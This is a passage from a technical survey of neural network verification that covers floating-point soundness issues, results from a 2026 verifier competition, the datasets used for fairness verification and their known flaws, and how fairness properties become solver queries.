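Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. As a result, the order of additions can change the answer. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly above 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural network computations across different hardware, notes that results can vary on deployed systems because software merges several operations into one and schedules them differently from run to run.

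Such errors are normally tiny, so they matter only where the margin between two labels is close to zero, but an attacker can search for those places. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Jia and Rinard, uses rounding errors to violate robustness certificates. It considers an attacker who can choose only the inputs to a fixed network, and a stronger one who can also choose the network's weights. The stronger attacker could also mislead CROWN, an incomplete verifier whose bounding method is part of α,β-CROWN.

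Jia and Rinard's counterexamples lay outside the certified region of the original test image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) strengthened the result with counterexamples inside the certified region of unaltered test images. These counterexamples started from ordinary photographs, whereas Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks specifically to deceive verifiers. But they came from a deliberate search for rounding errors, so we can infer little from them about how often such an error would change a label by accident.

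One remedy is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation, so the final interval always contains the exact result. This protects the verifier's own calculation. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier should also model the rounding in the deployed program, or that developers should use quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but its team chose a machine with a graphics processor for the competition. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates that remain valid under rounding.

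### Checking a counterexample

Rounding also complicates checking a counterexample, because the verifier and the organisers may compute slightly different outputs when they run the network on it. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, which meant that two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose a property requires an output below 1, and the largest output anywhere in the region is 0.99995. The property holds, so UNSAT is correct. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the input that produces 0.99995 is accepted as a counterexample, so SAT also counts as correct.

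For 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. The input had to lie exactly within the stated region. If the output broke the property exactly, the verifier earned 10 points and any verifier that had returned UNSAT was marked wrong. If the output came within 0.0001 of breaking the property, the verifier still earned 10 points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to mark other verifiers wrong.

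In the example, both verifiers would therefore still get full points, but the organisers would no longer treat the tolerated counterexample as proof that the property fails. They kept some leniency because rounding alone can make a genuine counterexample close to the boundary fail an exact check, as with the pair in the hiring network whose violation disappears in 64-bit arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that, although fixing which software is used makes borderline verdicts reproducible, a different program might still reach a different verdict.

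### The 2026 results

The regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Instances solved | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
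| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The last column combines wrong answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it is not a count of false proofs. Agate, for example, got no credit for any SAT answer because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

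Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines established techniques, such as bound propagation and integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on a graphics processor and that they think may be new. It solved only 56 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, which is based on years of research, and more than twice as many as nnenum, an older verifier from the same university. Building a competitive verifier has evidently become much quicker. Vibecheck had no recorded errors, which is encouraging, particularly on the two benchmarks designed to expose bugs, but it could still make mistakes on kinds of network that the competition doesn't include.

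### Saturation and soundness

Many of the benchmarks are close to saturation, where they no longer distinguish good verifiers from better ones. Even SuperSimple solved 46 per cent of all instances. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Of the 209 instances it left unsolved, 190 come from five benchmarks, all of which test the robustness of image classifiers. The ranking of the top verifiers therefore depends on a few benchmarks. The traffic-sign benchmark alone accounts for 39 of the 65 points between first and second place.

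Low error counts are weaker evidence of soundness than they seem, because the competition usually notices a false proof only when another verifier finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and returns UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. This is testing, and its developer describes these UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them and recorded only two errors. On LinearizeNN, a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing controller, it got full marks along with eight other verifiers. Other verifiers agree with nearly all of the 204 answers, so SobolBox was probably right, but it hadn't proved any of them.

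In four benchmarks (NN4Sys, VGG-16, ViT and YOLO), nobody found a counterexample. A program that returned UNSAT every time without reading the network would have scored 100 on each, and those 400 points would have put it not far behind nnenum. ACT earned 100 points on ViT with 200 proofs that no counterexample contradicted, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score there to 61.5. There are good reasons to withhold judgement on ACT's ViT result. Marabou's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2023 was unsound, and in 2026 ACT incurred penalties on seven of the eight distribution-shift instances that contain counterexamples.

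A more direct solution is to require evidence for UNSAT too. A branch-and-bound verifier could record how it split the region and the bounds that rule out a counterexample in each final piece. A separate, much simpler program could then check that the pieces cover the whole region and that every bound is valid, without repeating the search. For the hiring network, one entry in the record would cover scores of 4 and 5, where the output is at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men.

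Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods for producing such proofs are each tied to a particular verifier, so they can't test others. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. ACT already includes a partial check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds reveals a bug, but finding no such value doesn't prove that the bounds are right.

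### No single best verifier

Even if every answer were reliable, a ranking by total score would not show which verifier is best on which network. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, by König, Bosman and colleagues, used 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for CIFAR-10. It tested 100 local robustness properties on each, all with ε = 0.012. Five verifiers ran on CPUs with default settings, and none was best throughout.

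*Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) gives the detailed counts and adds three verifiers that use graphics processors. On the 2,500 instances with ReLU digit classifiers, VeriNet solved 1,799, nnenum 1,754 and Neurify 871. On the 2,500 with ReLU CIFAR-10 classifiers, Neurify solved the most, with 915, followed by VeriNet with 841 and nnenum with 76. There was no CIFAR-10 instance among these that all five could solve. Among the verifiers that use graphics processors, α,β-CROWN solved the most digit instances, with 2,247, and BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 instances, with 2,332 to α,β-CROWN's 1,828.

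To measure what each verifier adds to the others, the researchers calculated its marginal contribution. If $s(V)$ is the number of instances that at least one verifier in a set $V$ solves, the marginal contribution of verifier $v$ is

$$s(V) - s(V \setminus \{v\})$$

or the number of instances that only $v$ can solve. Neurify's marginal contribution on the digit classifiers was 26, higher than VeriNet's 16, although VeriNet solved twice as many instances. This measure can also be misleading. If two verifiers solve the same eight instances and a third solves one other, the first two both have a marginal contribution of zero. The researchers therefore also used the Shapley value, which averages a verifier's contribution over every order in which the verifiers could join the set. It gives the first two verifiers four each and the third one.

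Splitting the same computing time between two verifiers can solve more instances than giving it all to one. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers, Neurify and VeriNet with half an hour each would solve 963 instances, compared with 915 for Neurify alone with a full hour. Differences between verifiers don't always reflect the quality of their algorithms. Most of Neurify's failures on digits, for example, involved networks trained on images in a format it couldn't read, though that still matters to someone choosing software.

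The verifiers in this comparison date from around 2022, and the competition's 2026 results look more one-sided. α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, or tied for the most, in 22 of the 24 benchmarks. But developers see the competition's benchmarks in advance and can tune their verifiers to them, whereas König and colleagues tested the software as an ordinary user would find it. For a network unlike those in the competition, such as a small classifier of loan applicants, a high rank is a reason to try a verifier first, but other verifiers should be tried too.

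## The datasets about people used in fairness verification

Researchers test fairness verifiers on networks whose inputs describe people, and they train many of these networks on the same few public tabular datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness and catalogued 226 datasets. More than 100 datasets appeared only once, while Adult Census appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81, German Credit in 35 and Bank Marketing in 19. Biswas and Rajan chose Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing for their collection of 25 test networks, and later verification experiments added COMPAS.

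| Dataset | Origin | Records | Attributes | Label to predict | Usual protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | US household survey, 1994 | 48,842 | 14 | income above $50,000 | sex, race, age |
| German Credit | bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 | 1,000 | 20 | borrower kept to the loan contract | age, sex |
| Bank Marketing | Portuguese bank, 2008–10 | about 45,000 | 16 | client took out a term deposit | age |
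| COMPAS | Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | 7,214 | 6 as used with verifiers | new arrest within two years | race |

All four labels record something that a person did or that happened to them, not a decision made by an institution. A lender or a judge might base a decision on a prediction of such a label, but this is much more plausible for some labels than for others.

### Adult Census and its income threshold

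Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted the Adult dataset from the March 1994 Current Population Survey and donated it in 1996 to the machine learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The Census Bureau had drawn a representative sample and used trained interviewers, so the underlying data are good. The dataset's weakness is its prediction task, which Fabris and colleagues call contrived. Few institutions need to predict from someone's education, job and marital status whether that person earns more than $50,000, and a wrong prediction does not cause anyone to be denied a loan or a job.

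*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) identifies a less obvious problem with the $50,000 threshold. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and the share of people earning less than $50,000 was about 76 per cent overall, 88 per cent among Black people and 89 per cent among women. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and most women by nearly always predicting the lower label. A standard logistic regression on Adult is right for 85 per cent of all people, 91.4 per cent of Black people and 92.7 per cent of women. This pattern is odd for a fairness benchmark, since models are often less accurate for historically disadvantaged groups.

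Adult records only whether each person's income is above the threshold. To try other thresholds, Ding and colleagues matched its columns to the original Census records and recovered a slightly larger set of 49,531 people with their exact incomes. They then trained a new model at each of a range of thresholds between $6,000 and about $70,000. Both the accuracy and the gap between groups changed substantially with the threshold. Reaching demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions) reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. Studies that use only the standard threshold may therefore understate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fair.

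The threshold also matters for dependency fairness, although these experiments measured only group fairness. A network that predicted "below $50,000" for everyone would satisfy dependency fairness and be right about three-quarters of the time. The Adult networks in Biswas and Rajan's collection have accuracies between 78.6 and 85.2 per cent, so the least accurate is only a few percentage points better than that. A proof of fairness on Adult therefore means little unless the network's accuracy is reported with it.

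### Newer census tasks

Ding and colleagues also built replacements for Adult from the American Community Survey (ACS), which is sent to about 3.5 million US households a year and is mandatory by law. The table gives the size of each task for the whole country in 2018. Its last two columns give the accuracy of always predicting the more common label and of boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data.

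| Task | Label to predict | Attributes | Records | Same answer for everyone | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | income above $50,000 | 10 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | has public health insurance | 19 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | same address a year ago | 21 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | is employed | 17 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
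| ACSTravelTime | commute over 20 minutes | 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Every task includes age, race and sex. ACSIncome is probably a better test than Adult because giving everyone the same label works less well on it. ACSMobility looks less promising. Even a strong model scores only about two points higher than giving everyone the same label, so a network trained on it might label almost everyone the same way. Fairness would then be easy to prove, but the proof would not be very informative.

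The tasks come in 255 versions, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Ding and colleagues used these to test whether findings about group fairness hold across populations, and found that they often did not hold across states. One method, which transforms the data before training, reduced the gap in positive predictions between racial groups by 10 per cent in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent in some states and by close to 5 per cent in others. A model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another.

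Changes over time were much smaller. A model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate by 2018, but its gap between groups stayed almost constant. More data did not close such gaps. On the 1994 records, the model correctly identified 58.0 per cent of white high earners and 46.5 per cent of Black high earners, a gap of 11.5 points. With 2018 data and about 32 times as many records, the gap was 14.8 points.

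A complete proof of dependency fairness would avoid this problem. It covers every combination of attributes within the stated ranges, however rare, so a proof that holds in Ohio also holds in Hawaii. A certified share measured on a sample of people may change in another state, because people there may fall more often in the part of the domain where the proof failed.

The newer tasks keep some of Adult's limitations. ACSIncome uses the same $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult directly, although the accompanying software, folktables, lets users choose another. Predicting someone's commute, like predicting their income, is not a decision about that person. All the data also come from the United States, a limitation that Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

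### German Credit and the missing attribute

German Credit comes closest to a real decision. It describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a regional bank, with attributes such as savings, the length of the loan and time in the current job. The bank had already approved all of them, so the data contain no rejected applicants. The sample also includes 300 bad loans, a far higher share than the bank would normally have had. Approving everyone would be right for 70 per cent of the records, which is slightly better than the 69.3 per cent accuracy of one of the five German Credit networks in Biswas and Rajan's collection.

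For 25 years researchers also worked with faulty documentation. The statistician Ulrike Grömping listed the errors in a 2019 report, and UCI's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected release of the data. Some of the errors don't affect verification. For example, the old documentation reversed the two codes for foreign workers, so Germans seemed to make up fewer than 5 per cent of the borrowers. This mistake changes what an explanation of the network would mean, but not any number in the network.

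The error about sex can't be repaired in this way. German Credit combines sex and marital status in one column, and the old documentation assigned each code to a single sex, but one code covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. UCI therefore states that nobody can recover sex from the column. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset reported extracting sex or gender from it anyway.

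Biswas and Rajan also use sex as the protected attribute in the German Credit results they print. If a verifier proves that changing this attribute never changes the label, the proof is correct for the column, but it isn't evidence about sex discrimination because the column doesn't separate men from women. The experiments are still useful evidence about the verifier. Biswas and Rajan report consistent results for different protected attributes, and age, which German Credit records in years, is a sounder choice.

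### Bank Marketing

Bank Marketing records telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits. The calls date from 2008 to 2010; Simson and colleagues incorrectly place them in the late 2010s. A bank could use the prediction to decide whom to call, but it is unclear whether a sales call is a benefit or a nuisance, and so whether people who get fewer calls are worse off. Dependency fairness can be checked without settling this, because it does not depend on which label is better.

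One of the 16 attributes is the duration of the call, which the bank knows only after the call has ended. A network that uses this attribute therefore can't help the bank choose whom to call, which is the decision where its fairness would matter. The network can still be used to test a verifier's speed.

### COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial risk assessment tool that some US courts use. The dataset of the same name comes from ProPublica, an investigative newsroom that collected criminal records and risk scores in 2016 to find out whether the tool was biased against Black defendants. Courts use such predictions when they decide on bail, sentences and parole, so the task is far more realistic than Adult's. But judges can usually ignore the prediction, so a fair predictor doesn't guarantee a fair decision.

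Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the COMPAS file that most researchers use. ProPublica had data on new arrests up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they were assessed by 1 April 2014. It correctly removed people with later assessments if they had no new arrest, but it kept those who had one. As a result, the file of 7,214 people includes 998 who should not be there. Removing them lowers the share of people arrested again within two years from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent.

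The mistake doesn't change the false positive rate (the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had rated as high risk), because ProPublica selected the people without a new arrest correctly. It barely changes the false negative rate or the overall accuracy. But it does change the share of high-risk people who go on to have a new arrest, and a network trained on the file would probably predict new arrests too often. A verifier can't detect this, since dependency fairness doesn't refer to the true labels. The version of COMPAS used in verification experiments very likely contains the mistake, because it has 6,172 people, exactly the number that ProPublica's filters leave from the faulty file.

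*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, describes problems that correcting the file would not remove. The label records new arrests, but courts are concerned with new offences, and arrests depend partly on where police patrol. Only people who are free can commit a new offence, so the data can't show what those in detention would have done if released. The race column is also unreliable. It treats Hispanic as a race, although official statistics treat it as an ethnicity, and a study of other criminal justice data found that officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they recorded as Black.

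The record of past arrests has the same weakness as the label, and this is a particular problem for dependency fairness. A verifier pairs a Black and a white defendant with equal numbers of past arrests and requires the same label for both. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalls that police there constantly arrested Black men for trivial things. She could infer little about a Black man from three arrests, but a great deal about a white man. Two defendants who match in every column except race may therefore have behaved quite differently.

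### How preparation changes the test

Two experiments on the same dataset can use quite different inputs, because researchers choose columns, merge categories and convert words into numbers before they train a network. Papers often don't describe these steps. Simson and colleagues examined 262 prediction experiments from the fairness literature. For 98 of them, it was impossible to tell which columns the model had used, and for another 34 a reader had to guess.

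Dropping the column for a protected attribute can make a network pass a fairness check automatically, as in the car insurance example, where race was not an input. A network trained on Adult without the sex column would pass a check for sex bias, but it could still infer many people's sex from the column for relationship within the household, which includes the values "husband" and "wife". Other deletions are harmless because the column doesn't describe the person. Biswas and Rajan, for example, use 13 of Adult's 14 attributes and leave out a statistical weight that the Census Bureau calculated to make the sample representative.

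Merging categories leaves less to prove. The COMPAS file has six racial categories, which form 15 pairs, and for every pair a fair network must give the same label to people who match except for race. Verification experiments have reduced the six categories to white and non-white, which leaves one pair. Reducing the categories is also common outside verification. Simson and colleagues could reconstruct how 59 publications treated race in COMPAS. Of these, 38 discarded some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and only one used the data unchanged. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59. A network trained on the white/non-white version can't treat Asian and Hispanic defendants differently on the basis of this column, because the column no longer distinguishes them. If researchers discard a group, the proof doesn't cover anyone in it.

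Age raises a similar problem. Simson and colleagues looked at nine publications that used Bank Marketing and found seven different combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and way of preparing that attribute. Most treated age as protected and divided clients into two age groups, but in three different ways. One of these separates people aged 25 to 59 from everyone else. A network that receives only this grouping can't distinguish a client of 26 from one of 58, so it has to treat them equally. If the network receives age in years, the verifier has to prove that it treats them equally.

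To measure the effect of such choices, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions. They ranked the models by predictive performance and by equalised odds, a form of group fairness that compares error rates. The performance rankings agreed well between versions, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the fairness rankings hardly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.04. In one case, the second-fairest model on one version was the second-least fair on another. Dependency fairness is a different measure and may not be equally unstable, but the result is a good reason not to compare certified shares from two papers just because their datasets have the same name.

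Categories such as race or occupation also need a numerical code. With integer encoding, the network receives race as one number $c$, which runs from 0 to 4 in the Adult networks of Biswas and Rajan. Race then contributes

$$w \cdot c$$

to the sum entering a neuron in the first layer, where $w$ is a single weight. The contribution of category 4 is always four times that of category 1, although the order of the categories is arbitrary. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own input, which is 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else, so each category also has its own weight. The price is a larger input. In the Adult networks, four columns (employer type, marital status, relationship and race) have 7, 7, 6 and 5 possible values, so one-hot encoding would turn four inputs into 25.

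Integer and one-hot encodings both allow meaningless inputs, such as a race code of 2.5 or a one-hot vector that puts a person in two racial categories at once. The query has to exclude these inputs, or the verifier may return them as counterexamples.

Numerical columns often need rescaling as well, because training works better when all inputs have a similar size. A common formula maps Adult's weekly working hours, from 1 to 100, to a range from 0 to 1:

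$$x' = \frac{x - 1}{99}$$

A difference of five hours then becomes about 0.05, and queries must use the scaled value. Because of this scaling, a robustness test that perturbs every input by up to 0.1 would allow weekly hours to change by almost ten, but it could not change sex from 0 to 1. A robustness certificate for perturbations of that size would therefore not show whether the network treats men and women equally.

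Data preparation sometimes simplifies a column to make verification feasible. Capital gains in Adult go up to $99,999. Biswas and Rajan divided the Adult domain into 16,000 parts, in which no attribute spans more than ten units. If capital gains were recorded in dollars, they alone would need 10,000 intervals, and working hours would multiply that by ten, so the column must hold coarser steps. A proof about a network that uses this column covers the steps, not the original amounts, so anyone who deployed the network would have to group real applicants' capital gains in exactly the same way.

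Verification tests are easier to repeat than most fairness research because a published query and trained network fix the number, order and ranges of the inputs, so others don't have to prepare the data again. Biswas and Rajan published their networks and data for this reason. But many of the networks came from notebooks on Kaggle, a website where programmers share models and data, and a network file doesn't include the meanings of its codes, so the German Credit column would still have the wrong name.

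### Why verification papers keep the same datasets

The most practical reason for using these datasets is that they have few inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, whereas Adult has 13 inputs in Biswas and Rajan's version and COMPAS has six. Verifiers can divide up the whole input domain when it has so few dimensions, and small networks are accurate enough for the task.

Another reason is comparison with earlier work. Once a team has published results on 25 networks, the easiest way to show that a new verifier is better is to run it on the same 25. Bao and colleagues write that authors who leave out a familiar dataset risk rejection by reviewers, and that those who must add an experiment within a week use whatever free dataset has a column for race or sex. *Retiring Adult* traces the use of Adult in fairness research back to 2009, when it appealed to researchers partly because it had such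 columns.

Researchers who accept the criticism may still use the data. Bao and colleagues advise against using COMPAS as a generic example and recommend well-designed simulations to authors who need only a technical test. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on trade-offs between fairness criteria, acknowledges these objections but uses COMPAS because it improves on a method that earlier authors had demonstrated on that dataset. It presents the results only as a technical comparison. This position is reasonable and suits verification better than most fields, because an old or mislabelled dataset is a minor defect when the question is which of two verifiers settles more queries in 30 minutes. The defects described above count heavily against a paper, however, if it goes on to suggest that lending or sentencing has become fairer.

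Other familiar datasets would add some variety. Law School, which covers the performance of US law students, appeared in 17 of the articles that Fabris and colleagues surveyed, and Credit Card Default appeared in 11. Communities and Crime appeared in 26, but its records describe communities, so a pair of records that differ only in a protected attribute would represent two places rather than two people. No dataset in common use allows a test for religious discrimination. None of the 36 tabular datasets that Simson and colleagues studied recorded religion. Only three recorded disability or health, and no experiment used either as a protected attribute.

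Fairness researchers outside verification have begun to move on from Adult. Simson and colleagues noticed a rapid uptake of the ACS tasks in papers from 2023. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), on generating artificial data, uses ACSIncome for Utah and Alabama alongside two other census datasets. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) combines ACS tasks with 12 others, from sources including COMPAS and diabetes patients' records. But researchers still use Adult, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) counted 48 studies that used it.

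It is unclear whether any fairness verifier has been tried on the ACS tasks. ACSIncome has ten attributes, fewer than Adult's 13, and a verifier's work doesn't grow with the number of training records, so the size of the data is no obstacle. But the ACS tasks lack a shared set of trained networks with published results, like the one Biswas and Rajan provided for the older datasets.

*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) could supply part of the groundwork with FairGround, a collection of 44 tabular datasets with 4 to 1,941 attributes and 118 to more than 3.2 million records. FairGround lists different versions of a dataset as separate entries and provides defaults for the label, the protected attributes and how the data is prepared. If verification researchers trained their networks with these defaults, papers that named the same entry would at least use the same columns. Researchers could also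 use the datasets with more attributes to test how well fairness verifiers handle more than 20 inputs. The four usual datasets exceed 20 inputs only with one-hot encoding.

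## How a fairness requirement becomes a verification query

A dataset supplies the columns, codes and ranges for a fairness test, but a verifier also needs the fairness property written as a query. Biswas and Rajan build the query by describing a pair of people whose treatment would prove the network unfair. SAT means that such a pair exists, and UNSAT means that none does.

### From the definition to the formula

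For dependency fairness, the two people must agree on every unprotected attribute, differ in at least one protected attribute, and get different labels. Biswas and Rajan use two copies of the network with identical weights, so that one copy computes the output $y$ for person $x$ while the other computes $y'$ for person $x'$. If $A$ is the set of all attributes, $P$ the set of protected ones, and $lb_i$ and $ub_i$ the limits of attribute $i$, the query combines these constraints:

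$$
\begin{aligned}
&lb_i \le x_i \le ub_i \ \text{ and } \ lb_i \le x'_i \le ub_i && \text{for every } i \in A \\
&x_j = x'_j && \text{for every } j \in A \setminus P \\
&x_k \ne x'_k && \text{for every } k \in P \\
&(y < 0 \wedge y' > 0) \ \vee \ (y > 0 \wedge y' < 0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The verifier may choose any values that satisfy them all, however implausible the two people may be.

The constraint on the labels compares only the signs of the outputs. Many networks with two labels end in a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-y})$, which turns the output $y$ into a probability. The probability is above one half exactly when $y$ is positive, so the query can leave out the sigmoid, and the verifier doesn't have to handle an exponential.

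The constraint requires all protected attributes to differ, whereas the definition requires at least one to differ. This makes no difference with a single protected attribute, but with two it can hide discrimination. For example, a network could accept white men and Black women but reject equally qualified Black men and white women. If sex and race have two values each, the formula compares white men only with Black women, and Black men only with white women. It therefore finds no violation, although the network treats white men and white women differently. Requiring at least one protected attribute to differ would fix this.

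### A counterexample by hand

The query for the hiring network from the first section is small enough to solve on paper. The network takes an interview score $x_1$, the applicant's gender and the years of experience $x_3$, and it has two hidden neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Two copies of the network have four ReLUs in total. Each ReLU is either active, passing its sum on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero, so there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Within each combination the network is linear, and the query becomes a set of linear inequalities.

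Most combinations drop out immediately. The sum entering $h_1$ is always at least 2, so that neuron is active in both copies. The sum entering $h_2$ is 0.7 larger for a man than for the matching woman, so it can't be positive for her and negative for him. Three cases remain:

- If $h_2$ is inactive in both copies, the outputs are $0.4x_1 + 0.24x_3$ for the woman and 0.1 more for the man. Both are positive, so there is no violation.
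- If $h_2$ is active only for the man, the woman's output is again positive. The man's is $0.6x_1 - 0.16x_3 - 0.6$, which is never negative for the whole-number scores and years that belong to this case.
- If $h_2$ is active in both copies, the woman's output is $0.6x_1 - 0.16x_3$ and the man's is 0.6 lower.

In the last case, the two signs differ exactly when

$$0 < 0.6x_1 - 0.16x_3 < 0.6$$

A score of 2 and four years of experience give $1.2 - 0.64 = 0.56$, which lies in this range. The woman's output is 0.56 and the man's is −0.04, so she gets the positive label and he gets the negative one. A verifier would return SAT with this pair as its counterexample. Running the network confirms the counterexample, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal to 8.8 and 1.2 for the woman, and 9.3 and 1.9 for the man.

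The inequality has five whole-number solutions, but six of the 30 pairs get different labels. The inequality misses the pair with a score of 1 and no experience. The man's output in that pair is exactly zero, which the network classifies as negative, but the query requires an output strictly below zero. To catch every violation, a query has to treat zero the same way the deployed classifier does.

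Larger networks have too many combinations for this approach, and the second copy doubles the number of neurons. Fairify, Biswas and Rajan's verifier, therefore divides the input domain into parts. For each part, it removes the neurons that are inactive throughout that part and passes the remaining network to Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical formulas with arithmetic.

### Near matches and target groups

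To get ε-fairness, Biswas and Rajan replace the equality of unprotected attributes with

$$|x_j - x'_j| \le \varepsilon_j$$

and leave the rest of the query unchanged. If the hiring query allows experience to differ by one year, the number of pairs to check rises from 30 to 80. One new violation involves a woman with a score of 2 and three years of experience, whose output is 0.72, and a man with the same score and four years, whose output is −0.04. Dependency fairness raises no objection to her treatment, because a man with exactly her record also gets the positive label.

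A violation of ε-fairness still requires two people whose protected attributes differ. Two women with a score of 1, one with three years of experience and the other with four, get different labels, but this isn't a violation because both are women.

If an ε-fairness query covers a whole domain and allows an attribute to differ by even one step, a network can pass only if that attribute never affects the label. Suppose the query allows a difference of one year of experience. Among people with the same interview score, a woman with three years of experience must get the same label as a man with four, who must get the same label as a woman with five, and so on. Everyone with that score must therefore get the same label, regardless of experience. If the query allows a step in every unprotected attribute, everyone in the domain must get the same label.

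This makes a SAT result hard to interpret. For example, a rule that accepts anyone with at least four years of experience, and has no access to gender, violates ε-fairness because a woman with four years gets a different label from a man with three. The counterexample shows only that the rule has a threshold, which any useful classifier must have. UNSAT is a stronger result here than for dependency fairness, but it may also indicate that the network ignores information it should use.

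Targeted fairness changes the limits on the attributes instead. In Biswas and Rajan's example, a developer wants to know whether a network lends fairly to people in sales who have at least a high-school education and work more than 50 hours a week. The verifier then searches only within those limits. For the hiring network, it returns UNSAT when scores are limited to the range 3 to 5, although the network as a whole is unfair.

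Limits work well for ordered attributes such as working hours. Occupation codes have no natural order, so a target that covers both sales and clerical staff may need two queries. Narrow targets also help with diagnosis. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer who wanted a tool that could produce a hundred examples of a problem, to convince colleagues that it needed fixing. A single query ends with one counterexample, but separate queries can supply one for each part of the population where the network is unfair.

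### Merging two copies into one network

Most verifiers were built for local robustness, where every property concerns a single run of the network. The label at the chosen input is known in advance, so one run is enough to recognise a counterexample. Recognising a fairness violation requires comparing several runs. Boetius and Leue (2023) call a requirement that relates several runs to one another a hyperproperty in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*.

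Kim and colleagues explain that a robustness verifier applied to the whole domain would have to prove that everyone gets the same label. The query could instead fix one applicant's score and experience and vary only the gender, but for a single applicant it is easier to run the network twice, once for each gender value.

Boetius and Leue describe a general way round the problem, which is to build a larger network whose ordinary properties express the relation between runs. For the hiring example, the larger network has only two inputs, the score and the experience. A first layer turns them into two applicants by adding gender 0 for one and gender 1 for the other. Each applicant goes through a separate copy of the hiring network, and a final part combines the two outputs into a single number:

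$$g = \max\big(\min(y, y'),\ \min(-y, -y')\big)$$

This number is positive if both outputs have the same sign and negative if their signs differ. For the counterexample above, with outputs of 0.56 and −0.04, it is −0.04. The verifier then has to prove only that $g$ is never negative while the score ranges from 1 to 5 and the experience from 0 to 5, which is a standard query with a box of inputs and one limit on the output. A ReLU network can compute the maximum exactly, since

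$$\max(a, b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) + b$$

and the minimum follows by reversing the signs.

For a protected attribute with more than two values, Boetius and Leue use one copy of the network per value, so a network with five codes for race needs five copies. Because the first layer inserts the codes, the verifier can't return a meaningless code such as 2.5. Boetius and Leue didn't test the method, but they suggested α,β-CROWN as a suitable verifier. Kim and colleagues later tried that verifier on merged networks.

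Roy and colleagues identify two drawbacks of merging. The verifier checks a different file from the one the organisation deploys, so a mistake in the merging could produce a valid proof about the wrong network. The verifier also receives no indication that the two halves are copies of each other, so it can't reuse results from one half to reduce the computation for the other.

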